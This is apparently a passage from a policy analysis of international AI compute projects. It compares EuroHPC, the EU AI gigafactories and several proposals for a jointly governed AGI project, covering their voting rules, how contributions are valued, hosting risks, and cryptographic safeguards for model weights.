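Members of a shared AI project would also be spending more than CERN's members do. In July 2026 the European Union invited bids to build "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running AI models. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), the European Commission expects each one to need at least 4–5 billion euros. CERN's members together pay about 1.3 billion euros a year, so one gigafactory would cost three to four years of their contributions. *Europe opens bidding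 for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports a target of 30 billion euros for up to seven sites, or more than twenty years of CERN contributions. American companies are building larger sites.

CERN plans to use the Large Hadron Collider for more than twenty years, but AI chips go out of date much sooner. If a gigafactory's chips cost 3 billion euros and needed replacing every five years (both figures are invented), the replacements would cost 600 million euros a year on average, nearly half of what CERN's members pay each year for their whole laboratory.

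### What members could contribute

| Contribution | A way to value it | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The amount paid, converted on the day of payment | Whether money promised for later earns votes now |
| Chips | Their price on delivery, or the rent they would earn | How fast the value falls, and whose price to use |
| A site | Market rent plus the cost of preparing it | What the host gains in jobs, taxes and control |
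| Electricity | Metered use at an agreed price | Whether a subsidised local price counts |
| Engineers | Their salaries, or a fixed rate for each grade | Pay differs between countries more than skill does |
| Data | A licence fee, or the cost of collecting it | Quality, legal rights, and the fact that the giver keeps a copy |
| Existing models | What it would cost to train an equally good one today | The owner probably spent much more |

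Chips can be hard to value even though companies buy and sell them. A member with a chip industry may buy them at a discount and ask for credit at the list price. Their value also depends on the date used. If one member delivers its chips in January and another connects the power in September, the first will say that it met its obligation in January, while the others will point out that by September they could have bought better chips for the same money.

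Existing models are probably the hardest contributions to value. Suppose a member spent 500 million euros training a model two years ago and could now use better methods to train an equally good one for 100 million. The member will want credit for 500 million. If someone then releases a similar model for anyone to download, the other members may think the contribution is worth nothing. Members could license models and data to the project instead of counting them toward shares, much as ITER's members license inventions they made before joining.

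The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) already values some of these inputs. It is a public body in Luxembourg through which the EU and most European states buy supercomputers together. Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), EuroHPC credits contributions in kind at the cost recorded in the contributor's own accounts. An independent auditor certifies the figures, and EuroHPC can check the valuation method if doubts remain.

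Crediting actual cost has the opposite effect from ITER's fixed credits, because a host that spends more gets more credit for the same work. If two hosts run identical computers, one that spends 30 million euros a year on electricity gets more credit than one that spends 20 million. EuroHPC limits the problem by comparing the full cost of buying and running the machine when it chooses a host, so an expensive site is less likely to be chosen.

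A state may lend EuroHPC extra time on the state's own share of a computer, but the loan doesn't count towards what the state owes. This avoids a dispute over the price of the time, but it also gives states less reason to offer any.

### When the chips lose half their value

Suppose A contributes cash worth 40, B contributes chips worth 40, and C contributes a site and power worth 20. Two years later the chips are worth only 20, so the contributions total 80. If the members recalculate their shares from current values, B falls from 40% to 25%, A rises from 40% to 50%, and C rises from 20% to 25%.

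The members could instead have agreed on fixed credit, as at ITER, which would keep the shares where they began, or on Intelsat's method, under which they would reset the shares to match use. The last row of this table assumes that A uses 30% of the computing time, B 50% and C 20%, and that the charges they pay for it recover the lost value.

| Rule | Shares of A, B and C | Who bears the loss of 20 | Who can pass a decision at two thirds |
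|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed credit | 40%, 40%, 20% | A 8, B 8, C 4 | A and B together |
| Depreciation of B's chips | 50%, 25%, 25% | B 20 | A with either B or C |
| Reset by use | 30%, 50%, 20% | A 6, B 10, C 4 | B with either A or C |

The choice of rule determines who has a veto. A and B each have one under fixed credit. Only A has one under depreciation, and only B has one under the reset. C's vote never changes a result under fixed credit, but it can under the other two rules, even though C has done nothing differently.

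Fixed credit spreads the loss over all members, including those who had no part in choosing the chips. It favors B, which can contribute equipment just before a better generation comes out. Resetting by use makes the members who benefit most from the machines bear the loss. But it also gives the heaviest user the most votes, so a member could come to control the project simply by having many AI companies.

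The depreciation calculation above treats A's cash as though it were still in the bank, but the project has presumably spent it. If the project bought the same chips on the same day, A's contribution has also shrunk to 20 and each member should have a third. C might even deserve more than a third, because a site with a good power connection can gain value while chips lose it. Members who want to depreciate contributions need to record what the project did with each one.

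Depreciation also gives B a reason to deliver its chips as late as the treaty allows, although the project needs them early. The drafters could avoid much of this by crediting chips a year at a time, as they would credit electricity. Each year B would earn credit equal to that year's rental price for its working chips. Its share would fall unless it replaced them, and no member would have to guess in advance how fast chips lose value. The drawback is that B would sign the treaty without knowing how many votes it would have in five years.

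### What the host can do without a vote

In the example, C hosts all the equipment. Under fixed credit it could lose every vote and still stop the project by cutting off the power. Its courts could order the building closed, its parliament could pass an emergency law giving its own army first use of the chips, and its police could force the operators to hand over their passwords.

France has comparable legal authority over ITER's site, but it could do little with a half-built reactor that needs parts from six partners. A data centre, by contrast, is useful to whoever controls it from the day it opens. The model weights are even more exposed, because a host could copy them without the partners ever finding out.

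The partners would have some leverage over a host that seized the chips, because the chips would lose value quickly and the host would need to buy the next generation. If B makes the chips, B can refuse to sell it more. This gives the host a reason to keep to the agreement while it expects more deliveries, but the reason is weak if the host thinks the model it has just copied is worth more than all future deliveries.

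Splitting the equipment among sites would reduce what one host could take. If A, B and C each housed a third of the chips, a host that broke the agreement would have only its own share, and the others could carry on with the rest. EuroHPC spreads its computers by a simpler rule, under which a state that hosts one of its larger machines generally cannot bid for the next generation until five years after its selection.

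If every site needs a full copy of the weights, splitting the project across three sites does not protect the weights and triples the number of places from which someone could steal them. Splitting also makes training harder, since the sites have to exchange data constantly and one host can hold up a shared run by disconnecting. The EU's rules for gigafactories allow several sites in different countries, but the sites must have very fast links and work as a single technical system. At least one site must also be large enough to count as a gigafactory by itself. Its host could probably do without the others, which splitting is meant to prevent.

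Technical controls could help protect the weights. Cryptographers can divide a key into three parts so that any two restore it and one alone reveals nothing. If each member held a part, the host could not load the encrypted model without a partner's consent. Manufacturers might also make chips that run only software two members have approved.

Such controls would make secret use much more difficult, but they could not prevent the power from being cut. They are also weaker while the model is running, because the chips then have to work with the weights in usable form. A government that holds the machines would have plenty of time to look for a flaw. The members would also have to trust whoever designed the chips, and Stan notes that even Europe's gigafactories will depend on American chips. The United States could therefore restrict the supply of replacements to put pressure on a European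 project in which it has no vote.

### Votes in EuroHPC

EuroHPC's members are the EU, the participating states, and industry associations, which pay but do not vote. The EU holds half the votes and must cast them as a block. How the other half is split among the states depends on the decision. Members must first try to reach consensus, and they vote only if that fails.

| Decision | How the states vote | Needed to pass |
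|---|---|---|
| Director, administrative budget, new members | Equal votes | The EU and at least half of the states' votes |
| Plans for buying computers, choice of hosts | EU member states only, counted by state and by population | The EU and 55% of those states, with 65% of their population |
| Tenders for one computer, and its later sale | By contribution to that computer | 75% of all votes |
| Research and training programmes | Equal votes first, then by state and population | The EU and 55% of the states' votes, then the same test as for buying plans |

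The EU can block any decision, even on a mid-range computer for which it pays at most 35% of the cost. In ITER, by contrast, the draft rules gave Europe a smaller share of the votes than of the construction costs. The states accept the EU's veto, perhaps because most of them also help to govern the EU and can influence how it votes.

The 75% rule for individual computers can leave small contributors with votes that never affect a decision. Suppose a computer costs 400 million euros to buy and run. The EU pays 200 million, the host state pays 120 million, and four other states pay 20 million each. The EU then has 50% of the votes, the host has 30%, and the others have 5% each. Together, the EU and the host have 80%, which is enough to pass anything. The EU and the four other states have only 70%, so they can pass nothing without the host. Any state that supplies more than half of the states'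 money has the same veto.

Contributions in kind earn votes on decisions about a computer only if an independent expert or auditor has certified them beforehand. This protects the other members from inflated claims, and a host must therefore settle the value of its electricity and staff before the decisions it wants to influence.

EuroHPC is stricter than CERN or ITER about missed payments. If a member defaults on its financial contribution, EuroHPC warns it and suspends its votes until it pays, and the board can end its membership. The other members do not have to cover the gap. Leaving EuroHPC is easier than leaving ITER. A member must give six months' notice and owes only what EuroHPC had committed before the notice.

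### Dividing computing time

The four small contributors in the example still have a reason to pay, because their money buys computing time. The EU's share of the time on a computer matches its share of the cost. That share can reach 50% on the largest machines, which EuroHPC owns outright, and 35% on the mid-range ones, which it owns jointly with the states. The host state, or the group of states behind the host, gets the rest. If a group divides its part by contribution, as the regulation intends, each small contributor gets 5% of the time and can run its own projects without needing the others' votes.

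The EU's share of computing time is free for public bodies and for companies working on EU-funded research. Most of these users have to publish what they learn. EuroHPC can sell up to a fifth of the EU's time at market prices. The EU can also demand direct access for an emergency, or for anything it considers essential to its security and defence, so its urgent work can take priority over that of the state hosting the machine.

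The host runs the computer under a contract governed by EU law, and the EU's Court of Justice hears disputes about it. Every January the host must send EuroHPC an audit report and figures on how it allocated computing time. These are strong safeguards, but they work because the host is already subject to that court. A project that included the United States or China would have no such court.

EuroHPC also avoids most of the depreciation problem by keeping a separate account for each computer. A state that paid in 2022 gets votes and time on the machine it helped to buy, but not on the next one, so EuroHPC never has to weigh old contributions against new ones when dividing the same pool. After at least five years, EuroHPC can transfer one of its largest machines to the host, which pays for its remaining value. By then, the members have shared the loss in value in proportion to what they paid.

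The drawback of this arrangement is that members never build up a permanent stake in the whole. Each purchase needs a new round of commitments, and a state with no money that year gets no share of the newest machine. That is tolerable for a fleet of research computers, but it would be harder to accept in a project where everything depended on one very large machine.

### The AI Factories and the auditors

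In June 2024 the EU also made EuroHPC responsible for setting up AI Factories, which combine a supercomputer suited to AI with support for the companies and researchers who use it. The EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running the computers (IEU Monitoring, 2024). EuroHPC called for hosts in September and chose seven in December, awarding them about 765 million euros.

EuroHPC moved quickly for a body with some thirty governments on its board, but the European Court of Auditors found in its report on 2024 that it had cancelled or postponed several other planned investments to pay for the AI Factories. EuroHPC committed only 22% of its 2024 budget for digital infrastructure, down from 89% the year before.

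The auditors also compared what the members had promised for 2021–2027 with what they had contributed by the end of 2024:

| Member | Target | Contributed | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | €3,151 million | €915 million | 29% |
| Participating states | €2,989 million | €140 million | 5% |
| Industry associations | €900 million | €2.8 million | 0.3% |

The states' figure understates their contribution because it leaves out the money they pay directly to contractors. Industry did fall short, mainly because of the rules. The associations could contribute only in kind, to one small category of research grants. They could not help to buy supercomputers or set up AI Factories, which make up about 70% of EuroHPC's activities. The auditors had pointed this out in earlier years and expected the associations to keep missing the target until the EU changed either the rules or the target.

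EuroHPC had enough cash to spend faster. It ended 2024 with 905 million euros in hand, but 14 of the 39 extra posts it should have filled by the end of 2023 were still empty. It had also paid advances to a supplier in financial difficulty and estimated that it could lose up to 88 million euros.

Valuing contributions in kind also took a long time. Under the previous research programme, the states had reported 51.9 million euros in running costs for the computers, and EuroHPC had not yet validated any of it. The auditors' figures cover money and staff, but not how fully researchers use the machines.

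### Gigafactories and private money

The AI Factories can train mainly medium-sized models. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a larger type of site, the gigafactory, and in December the European Parliament, which had only an advisory role, backed the idea by 604 votes to 37. Parliament wanted the law to define a gigafactory as having more than 100,000 advanced AI chips (European Parliament, *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)*, 2025). The final law, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026), sets no number in its definition. According to its preamble, a gigafactory is expected to have at least three to four times as many chips as the most powerful AI Factories.

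The new law brings in private partners on a scale that the old rules prevented. The EU pays for at most 17% of a site's computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match that. A consortium, which will usually include companies, pays for everything else, including all the running costs. Each party's share of the computing time equals its share of the equipment cost. If the equipment costs 3 billion euros, the EU pays its maximum and the states match it exactly, the EU and the states each pay 510 million and get 17% of the time. The consortium pays the remaining 1.98 billion and gets 66%.

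The consortium also manages the site. The EU and the states that pay for it sit on a separate public body, which has to approve three kinds of decision in advance:

- access for foreign customers who might threaten the EU's interests or security
- major changes in ownership, control or finances, or moving critical equipment outside the EU
- a significant change in the site's purpose

When EuroHPC's own board votes on matters concerning this body, the EU has half the votes and the states share the rest according to how much money they have committed. Contributions in kind do not count towards a state's votes, unlike under the rule for supercomputers. A state like C, which offered only land and electricity, would have no votes.

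The law lets the public side either buy part of the equipment or promise to buy computing time. If it buys equipment, it keeps its part for at least five years. When the consortium then takes over, the EU receives the remaining value as more computing time rather than cash. Under the call for bids, however, the public side will promise to buy time, and the consortium will build the site with its own money, knowing that the EU and the states will be customers. The public side avoids owning chips that lose value, but it could still bear some of the loss. If it agrees now on a price for computing time in 2030 and computing becomes much cheaper, it will pay too much.

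Most of the public money is still uncertain. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that the EU hopes for more than 10 billion euros from public budgets and another 20 billion from private investors. According to Open Future, the EU has committed 1 billion so far, and another 4 billion depends on a post-2027 budget that its members have not adopted. Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* reported that France planned to contribute 100 million euros. That is about 2% of the cost of one site. The Commission wants the sites to be running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). That would be three years after it proposed them, and chips that were new when it did so will be well out of date.

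The consortia also have to find customers for the remaining two thirds of the time. The call allows large global cloud companies to be main customers, especially in the early years, and to run their own services on the capacity they rent. Open Future objects that these are likely to be the same companies whose dominance of European computing the EU wants to reduce. Bidders must present a plan, with dates, for reducing their dependence on a few big customers. The public body could also refuse a foreign customer that raised security concerns, but it would be reluctant to if the site could not pay its bills without that customer.

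## Proposals for a joint AI project and how their voting rules would work

The gigafactories would mainly provide computing time. Other proposals go further, with governments jointly developing the most capable AI systems and deciding together what to do with them. Most of these proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition. In 2025 Forethought used it to mean AI that can match the best people in practically every kind of economically valuable mental work. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets a higher bar, requiring AGI to be able to do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people can do, more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

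### Four designs

The 2026 note proposes an "Intelsat for AGI". Unlike most such proposals, it includes a draft treaty with numbers, though it describes the details as almost certainly wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus four countries important to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other governments and very large companies could buy in later. Taiwan would not be a founder, because its absence might make China more willing to join. The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the work. Members would forbid anyone else to train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations unless the project approved and supervised it.

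*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, sets out a European plan for a joint AI project. The founders would be the EU and its close neighbours, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. They would need 30 to 35 billion euros for the first three years, including about 25 billion for data centres. The plan does not copy CERN's equal voting, despite the paper's title.

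*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other training runs above a certain size, and the suggested limit is a thousand times lower than the one in the 2026 draft treaty. The paper sets aside whether governments would agree to this.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a project without the United States or China. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and some compute but not enough to keep up with the leaders alone.

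| Design | Members | Votes | Sites | Release of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, then other buyers | By equity | Half the compute in the United States, half in other founders | By two-thirds vote |
| CERN for AI | EU and neighbours, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | Partly by investment | A central site and several compute hubs | Open, licensed or run in-house, depending on the danger |
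| MAGIC | Open to every state | Not specified | One very secure site, or fewer than ten laboratories | Only after safety checks |
| Bridge-power partnership | Mid-sized AI countries | Not specified | A few core facilities | Left to the founders |

The missing voting rule is a bigger problem for MAGIC than for the bridge powers, because a bridge power that lost an important vote could leave and work with someone else, while a MAGIC member would have no lawful alternative. *Taking control* (2023), another account of MAGIC, proposes letting development go ahead once world leaders and AI experts have determined that it is safe. The members would still need a way to decide when the leaders disagreed.

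### Who controls the "Intelsat for AGI"

The 2026 proposal divides ownership of the project into four parts. The United States gets 52%, and the other eight founders get 15% between them. Another 10% is for countries "in good standing", meaning those that have not trained very large models without permission or attacked members. Half of that 10% is split equally among these countries and half by population, so if every country qualified, India would get about 0.9% and Tuvalu 0.03%. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages.

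The founders invest in proportion to their equity. If the countries in good standing get their 10% free, the investors pay the whole cost but own only 90% of the project. The United States, with 52% of the equity, would then pay 52/90 of the cost, or 57.8%. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. The United States would owe about $578 billion of that, the other founders $167 billion together, and later buyers $256 billion.

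Votes are allocated by equity, and most decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States, which would hold most of the equity, could make them alone. Major decisions need a two-thirds majority. In the draft treaty, these include the choice of AI company, limits on the values that the company trains into the system, the use and release of models, and amendments to the treaty. The list does not mention the budget or the size of the next training run, which could matter as much for safety.

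If all the equity carried votes, the nine founders would have 67%, enough to pass a major decision even if everyone else objected. They would clear the threshold by only a third of a percentage point, so any founder with a larger share than that could block the decision unless some later buyers voted for it.

But companies may buy equity without getting votes. If they bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity would vote, and the American voting share would be

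$$\frac{52}{100-23} = 67.5\%$$

The United States could then pass a two-thirds vote alone. It could also do so before anyone had bought the 23%, so it would have this power at the start of the project, when the project had to choose the AI company and set the first rules for its models.

The proposal is also unclear about whether the equity of countries in good standing carries votes. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as something members get in addition to the benefits of good standing, which suggests that this equity carries no votes. If so, the American share of the votes would be even higher.

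| Who has bought the 23% | American votes if good-standing equity votes | American votes if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Countries, all of it | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| Countries and companies, half each | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Companies, all of it, or nobody yet | 67.5% | 77.6% |

If the good-standing equity carries votes, other countries would have to buy more than one percentage point of equity to bring the United States below two thirds of the vote. If it does not, they would have to buy more than 11 points.

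The proposal's summary also requires at least two thirds of the founders, six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. The United States would then need five partners however much equity companies bought, and any four founders could block a major decision. This is a double majority like the one in CERN's Finance Committee, except that here the count of members protects the small investors from the large one.

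The draft treaty's voting clause leaves this safeguard out and requires only two thirds of the votes. That may be an oversight, but a government that signed the draft as written would have no protection at the start, and the United States could even amend the treaty alone. Intelsat's interim agreement of 1964 was less favourable to the United States, which had 61% of the votes but still needed partners for important decisions.

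Restoring the clause would make New Zealand's consent count as much as Japan's, but New Zealand might have no seat on the board. If the eight divided their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would get about 0.2%, and the board has seats only for countries with more than 1% of the investment. The treaty would therefore have to let founders consent outside the board.

Drafters could also measure the two-thirds threshold against all the equity, including equity without votes. The United States would then always need 14.7 points from others, no matter who had bought the rest. But if the good-standing equity carried no votes, nearly all of those points would have to come from the other founders before any sales. Those founders would hold only 15 points between them, so almost any one of them could block a major decision.

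The draft is an interim arrangement, as Intelsat's first agreement was. Permanent terms must follow within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that is sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. The list of major decisions does not include appointing this committee, so the United States might be able to choose the people who decide when the five years begin.

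### Shared shutdown switches and divided model weights

Half the computing power would be in the United States, and a vote cannot stop a government from seizing machines on its own territory. The proposal therefore adds two technical safeguards, which are also missing from the draft treaty. The leaders of all the founding states would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights so that nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

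Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method in cryptography, could do this. Call the key to the encrypted weights *k*, and hide it in a curve with five other randomly chosen numbers:

$$f(x) = k + a_1x + a_2x^2 + a_3x^3 + a_4x^4 + a_5x^5$$

Each of the nine founders gets one point on the curve. Any six points determine the whole curve, including its value at zero, which is *k*. Five points fit every possible key equally well, so five founders working together would learn nothing. (In practice the calculation uses a finite set of whole numbers.)

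This would stop the United States from unlocking a stored model by itself. But it would also let any six of the other eight founders unlock one without the United States and run it on the chips outside American territory, even though the voting rule gives the United States a veto over using a model. If the drafters want the key to match the voting rule, they have to make the American part of the key required to unlock a model.

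A divided key gives little protection while the chips are using the weights, and training can last for weeks or months. An American government that wanted to take over could send officials to the company during that time. The shutdown switches are meant to cover this case, since the weights are much less useful without enough chips to run them.

Forethought does not specify how many leaders must act to shut down a data centre. If one is enough, each founder has a veto over the whole project, and a government could use it in an unrelated dispute. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a more flexible version. Several countries hold cryptographic keys and regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which run only while enough messages arrive.

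Suppose the eight partners of the United States hold the keys and each data centre needs three messages to keep running. The machines keep running if five countries withhold their messages, but stop if six do. The host gains nothing by cutting the communication line, because the machines also stop when no messages arrive. It could still try to replace the part that checks the messages, so this arrangement would probably give the partners time but no guarantee.

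A milder version would give each founder a switch for only the chips it owned. The United States might accept that more easily, but its partners could then do little about the chips the United States owned.

### A CERN for AI without the largest owner of compute

Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. Under a contribution scale based on national income, like CERN's, the United States would pay roughly 60% of the cost of a project among the nine founders above. Under equal voting it would get one vote in nine. A second vote count, weighted by contribution, would let it block budgets but not the release of a model. An American government would seem to have little reason to agree to these terms, and most of the compute belongs to companies, which could not be members.

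Petropoulos and colleagues avoid the problem by not including the United States. A board of political representatives would appoint the director and approve major steps. Votes would be partly weighted by investment, and the most important matters would require a supermajority. The founders would set the exact weights and thresholds.

If half the votes were split equally among members and half followed CERN's contribution scale for 2026, Germany, which pays 20.4%, would have 12.2% of the votes, and Estonia would have 2.1%. If a decision needed two thirds of the votes, Germany, Britain and France together could not block it, but they could with Italy. If votes followed contributions alone, Germany and Britain would be enough to block it. Mixing the two rules would make it harder for the largest payers to block a decision, without giving control to the small ones.

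New members would need approval from a supermajority of all members and of the founders. The board could suspend the votes of a member that shared technology without permission, and could expel it in extreme cases. ITER has neither power, as Russia's continued membership shows.

Without the United States, the laboratory would have trouble keeping up. Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of AI chips at four years, so replacing 25 billion euros' worth of data centres over that period would cost about 6 billion a year, nearly five times what CERN's members contribute in total each year. They argue that money is not decisive, because the Chinese company DeepSeek did well with far fewer resources than its American rivals. DeepSeek's success is better evidence that the laboratory could stay close to the leaders than that it could overtake them.

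#### Publishing results that could be dangerous

CERN's duty to publish would be risky for an AI laboratory, because nobody can recall model weights once others have copied them. Petropoulos and colleagues propose three stages. The laboratory would publish its early models. Once models became too dangerous to publish, it would license the weights to approved companies in return for funding. If this also became too risky, it would keep the weights and let customers use the models only through its own computers.

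The board would approve the important steps, and the effect of requiring a supermajority would depend on what happens when a vote fails. If the laboratory publishes a model unless two thirds vote to withhold it, a minority can force the release of a dangerous model. Requiring two thirds to publish would instead let a minority keep a harmless model secret, but that mistake is easier to correct later.

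Safety research can also be dangerous to publish. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a method that gets the same performance from a smaller, more controllable model. Someone could apply the method to the largest models and make them much more capable. They therefore propose that MAGIC check its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

Withholding results would also make equal voting harder to accept than it is at CERN, because the votes would determine who received what.

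### Pooling compute among middle powers

The main argument for a bridge-power partnership is that training a model costs the same however many countries use it, so sharing that cost saves each of them a lot. The cost of running the model rises with the number of users, so each country would pay for its own users in any case. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the cluster of chips will cost $20.6 billion. Ten equal partners would each pay $660 million for the training run, though a leading laboratory may need several a year.

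They also point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The 87 include people who left years ago for American companies, so they are potential recruits rather than an existing workforce.

The plan calls for quick decisions and leaders with real autonomy, and suggests that each member's licences and access could depend on what it contributes. No member would be as dominant as the United States was in Intelsat, so equal votes would be easier to accept. But the project would need a strong director or low voting thresholds to decide quickly, because no member could push a decision through when the others disagreed.

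A voluntary and much smaller form of pooling has already begun. In October 2026, Canada agreed to join EuroHPC's European supercomputer programme (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). Canadian researchers and start-ups will be able to use Jupiter, a large machine in Germany, and the other computers that the EU helps to fund. According to Loupia (2026), in *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*, Europe and Canada together still fall well short of the giant American data centres. Canada would have little say over new machines, because only the EU and its member states vote on what to buy and where to put it.

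Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers cannot match the United States or China individually but can keep some freedom of choice by working together. This goal is more modest than building the best models, and shared access to existing machines may partly achieve it. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* calls for a single large research centre in Europe and argues that the Commission's current initiatives are far too small.

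### Dividing the work as ITER did

An AI project could also have each member contribute a different part. One could supply chips, another electricity and buildings, a third carefully labelled data, and a fourth safety tests. These jobs are fairly separate, and members could agree on how much credit to give for each.

Training would be much harder to divide among members. Engineers repeatedly change the code and the mix of data as they see how a model is learning, and each change can affect everything else. ITER's members argued for years over far less frequent design changes. Fixed credits would also become outdated. If a new method made labelled data unnecessary, a member could spend two years earning credit for data the project no longer needed.

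Dividing the work would have mixed effects on security. A member that only prepared data would never need the model's weights, which fits MAGIC's plan to let scientists see only their own part. But testers would need the finished model, as would every site that trained or ran it. Dividing the work would also spread know-how. ITER's members wanted this, but the founders of an AI project would mostly want to control who gets that know-how.

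The bridge-power plan therefore uses a few core facilities, fewer than one per member, and connects other data centres to them. It cites French and British work on federated learning, in which several centres train one model together while each keeps its own data. The plan's designers still expect concentrated compute to perform somewhat better than distributed compute.

The makers of AI chips already divide their work among countries, without a treaty. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need, and Taiwan's TSMC makes the chips. Forethought called both irreplaceable for now. The Netherlands would therefore have much more influence than its share of the eight founders' 15% suggests, much as Russia does in ITER. It could lose that influence once the United States had enough chips or its own factories, but it would keep its votes. It therefore has good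 reason to insist on a strong voting rule while it is still hard to replace.

### Objections to building AGI together

#### More countries, more leaks

Each additional member increases the number of people who could steal the weights or the methods. Bostrom thinks this risk would be especially high in a CERN for AI, with staff from many countries who might have diplomatic protection. Supporters answer that a project can admit many members while limiting who has access to sensitive work. In Forethought's proposal, founding members would have full access and later members less. Petropoulos and colleagues would reserve the most sensitive work for an in-house team.

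This answer seems right but incomplete, because it leaves most members paying for work they cannot inspect. Whether a joint project would leak more also depends on what it is compared with. Forethought expects it to be harder to secure than a purely American government project, but possibly easier to secure than private companies, because governments would be more involved.

#### Slow decisions

Intelsat's founders took two years to get from the American law of August 1962 to a signed agreement, which Forethought considers fast. At the growth rate Abecassis and colleagues use, the cost of a leading training run rises almost sixfold in that time. If a joint AI project took as long to negotiate, a budget agreed at the start would be far too small by the time governments signed.

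Starting with a few allies and an interim agreement would speed up a joint project, as would leaving daily decisions to a director. The Intelsat design also lets the United States decide most things alone, so it gains speed mainly by giving the partners less control.

Slow decisions do more harm if the project has no monopoly. If rivals are close behind, a project whose council takes three months to approve a training run may lose its lead. If nobody else may train such models, the delay does much less harm and could even be useful. Forethought wants a monopoly partly so that developers can pause for a few months at dangerous moments. But none of the designs creates a monopoly by itself. Bostrom notes that even Intelsat did not stop the Soviet Union from setting up its own system, and doubts that the powers capable of building AGI would now give up their own projects.

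#### Too much power in one place

A project with a monopoly on AGI could become dangerous, whatever its members intended. Forethought lists abuse of power and less innovation among the drawbacks of such a project compared with well-regulated private companies. Its main reply to the concern about abuse of power is that several democracies are less likely to support a dictatorship than one government acting alone, because each would fear losing out to the others and would demand checks.

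The reply depends on whether the checks work. Under the draft treaty as written, the partners could at first stop almost nothing, and the technical safeguards appear only in the summary. If the founders' clause, the switches and the divided key were all in place, an American president would need five other governments to cooperate in order to release a model lawfully, and would risk losing the data centres by ignoring them. A government would still have several ways around these checks.

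#### Why a leader would share

The United States already has most of the compute and the leading companies, so it may see little reason to give allies a vote. Forethought points out that the country had a similar lead in satellites and chose to share control without much pressure from its allies. It argues that sharing control of AGI would bring the United States foreign talent and chipmaking, help with the cost, and greater legitimacy. The 2026 note adds that allies could threaten, for example, to withhold chipmaking machines, close their markets or sell to China instead.

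Many of these threats seem unlikely today, as the note says. It argues that this would change if governments believed AGI was close, because they would then risk losing all influence. But the same belief would make the United States more reluctant to share. The Intelsat case does not show which effect would be stronger, because satellites never threatened to make one country so much more powerful than the rest.

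The companies would also need a reason to cooperate. Forethought suggests paying for training runs three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise do. Bostrom replies that they may still prefer running their own projects to doing contract work for an international body.

### Buying shares in private developers

Bostrom proposes open global investment, in which one or more ordinary companies, rather than a new organisation, would develop AGI, and people, pension funds and governments all over the world could buy their shares. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them or force foreign shareholders to sell. To make the promise more credible, a company could put data centres in several countries and give foreign governments the kind of keys described above.

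This would need no treaty at the start and little or no public money. It would also give rich and powerful people in many countries a personal reason to oppose a seizure of the company. Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to compare it with an American government project. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. World share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92, while a project that belonged equally to all Americans and to nobody else would be more unequal, at about 0.96. Bostrom's comparison does not cover a project owned by many governments.

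Owning shares does not necessarily bring control. Bostrom's example has three classes of share that earn the same profit but carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes. Suppose that a company issues 90 shares of the first class, nine of the second and one of the third:

| Class | Share of profits | Votes | Voting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90 | 7.6% |
| B | 9% | 90 | 7.6% |
| C | 1% | 1,000 | 84.7% |

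Bostrom suggests that any one country might hold up to about 20% of the company. A country that held 20% in Class A shares would get a fifth of the profits but only 1.7% of the votes. Bostrom presents the numbers as an illustration and would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread. The founders or the host government might want to keep the Class C shares, so a buyer should check the voting rights before the percentage on offer.

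Shareholders also have no right to use what the company makes. The United States could ban the export of its best models for military reasons. Foreign investors would still receive dividends but could fall behind in technology. Bostrom accepts that rivals such as China would therefore probably keep their own projects, though perhaps with less urgency. The host country would collect most of the company's taxes, whereas a treaty could exempt the members' profits from tax.

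Bostrom notes that the existing system already partly resembles this model, since anyone can buy shares in several of the large companies involved. A government that mainly wants a share of the profits can start buying without waiting for the others to agree. One that wants to influence which AI models a company releases would need shares with many votes, and even then the host's regulators could overrule it.
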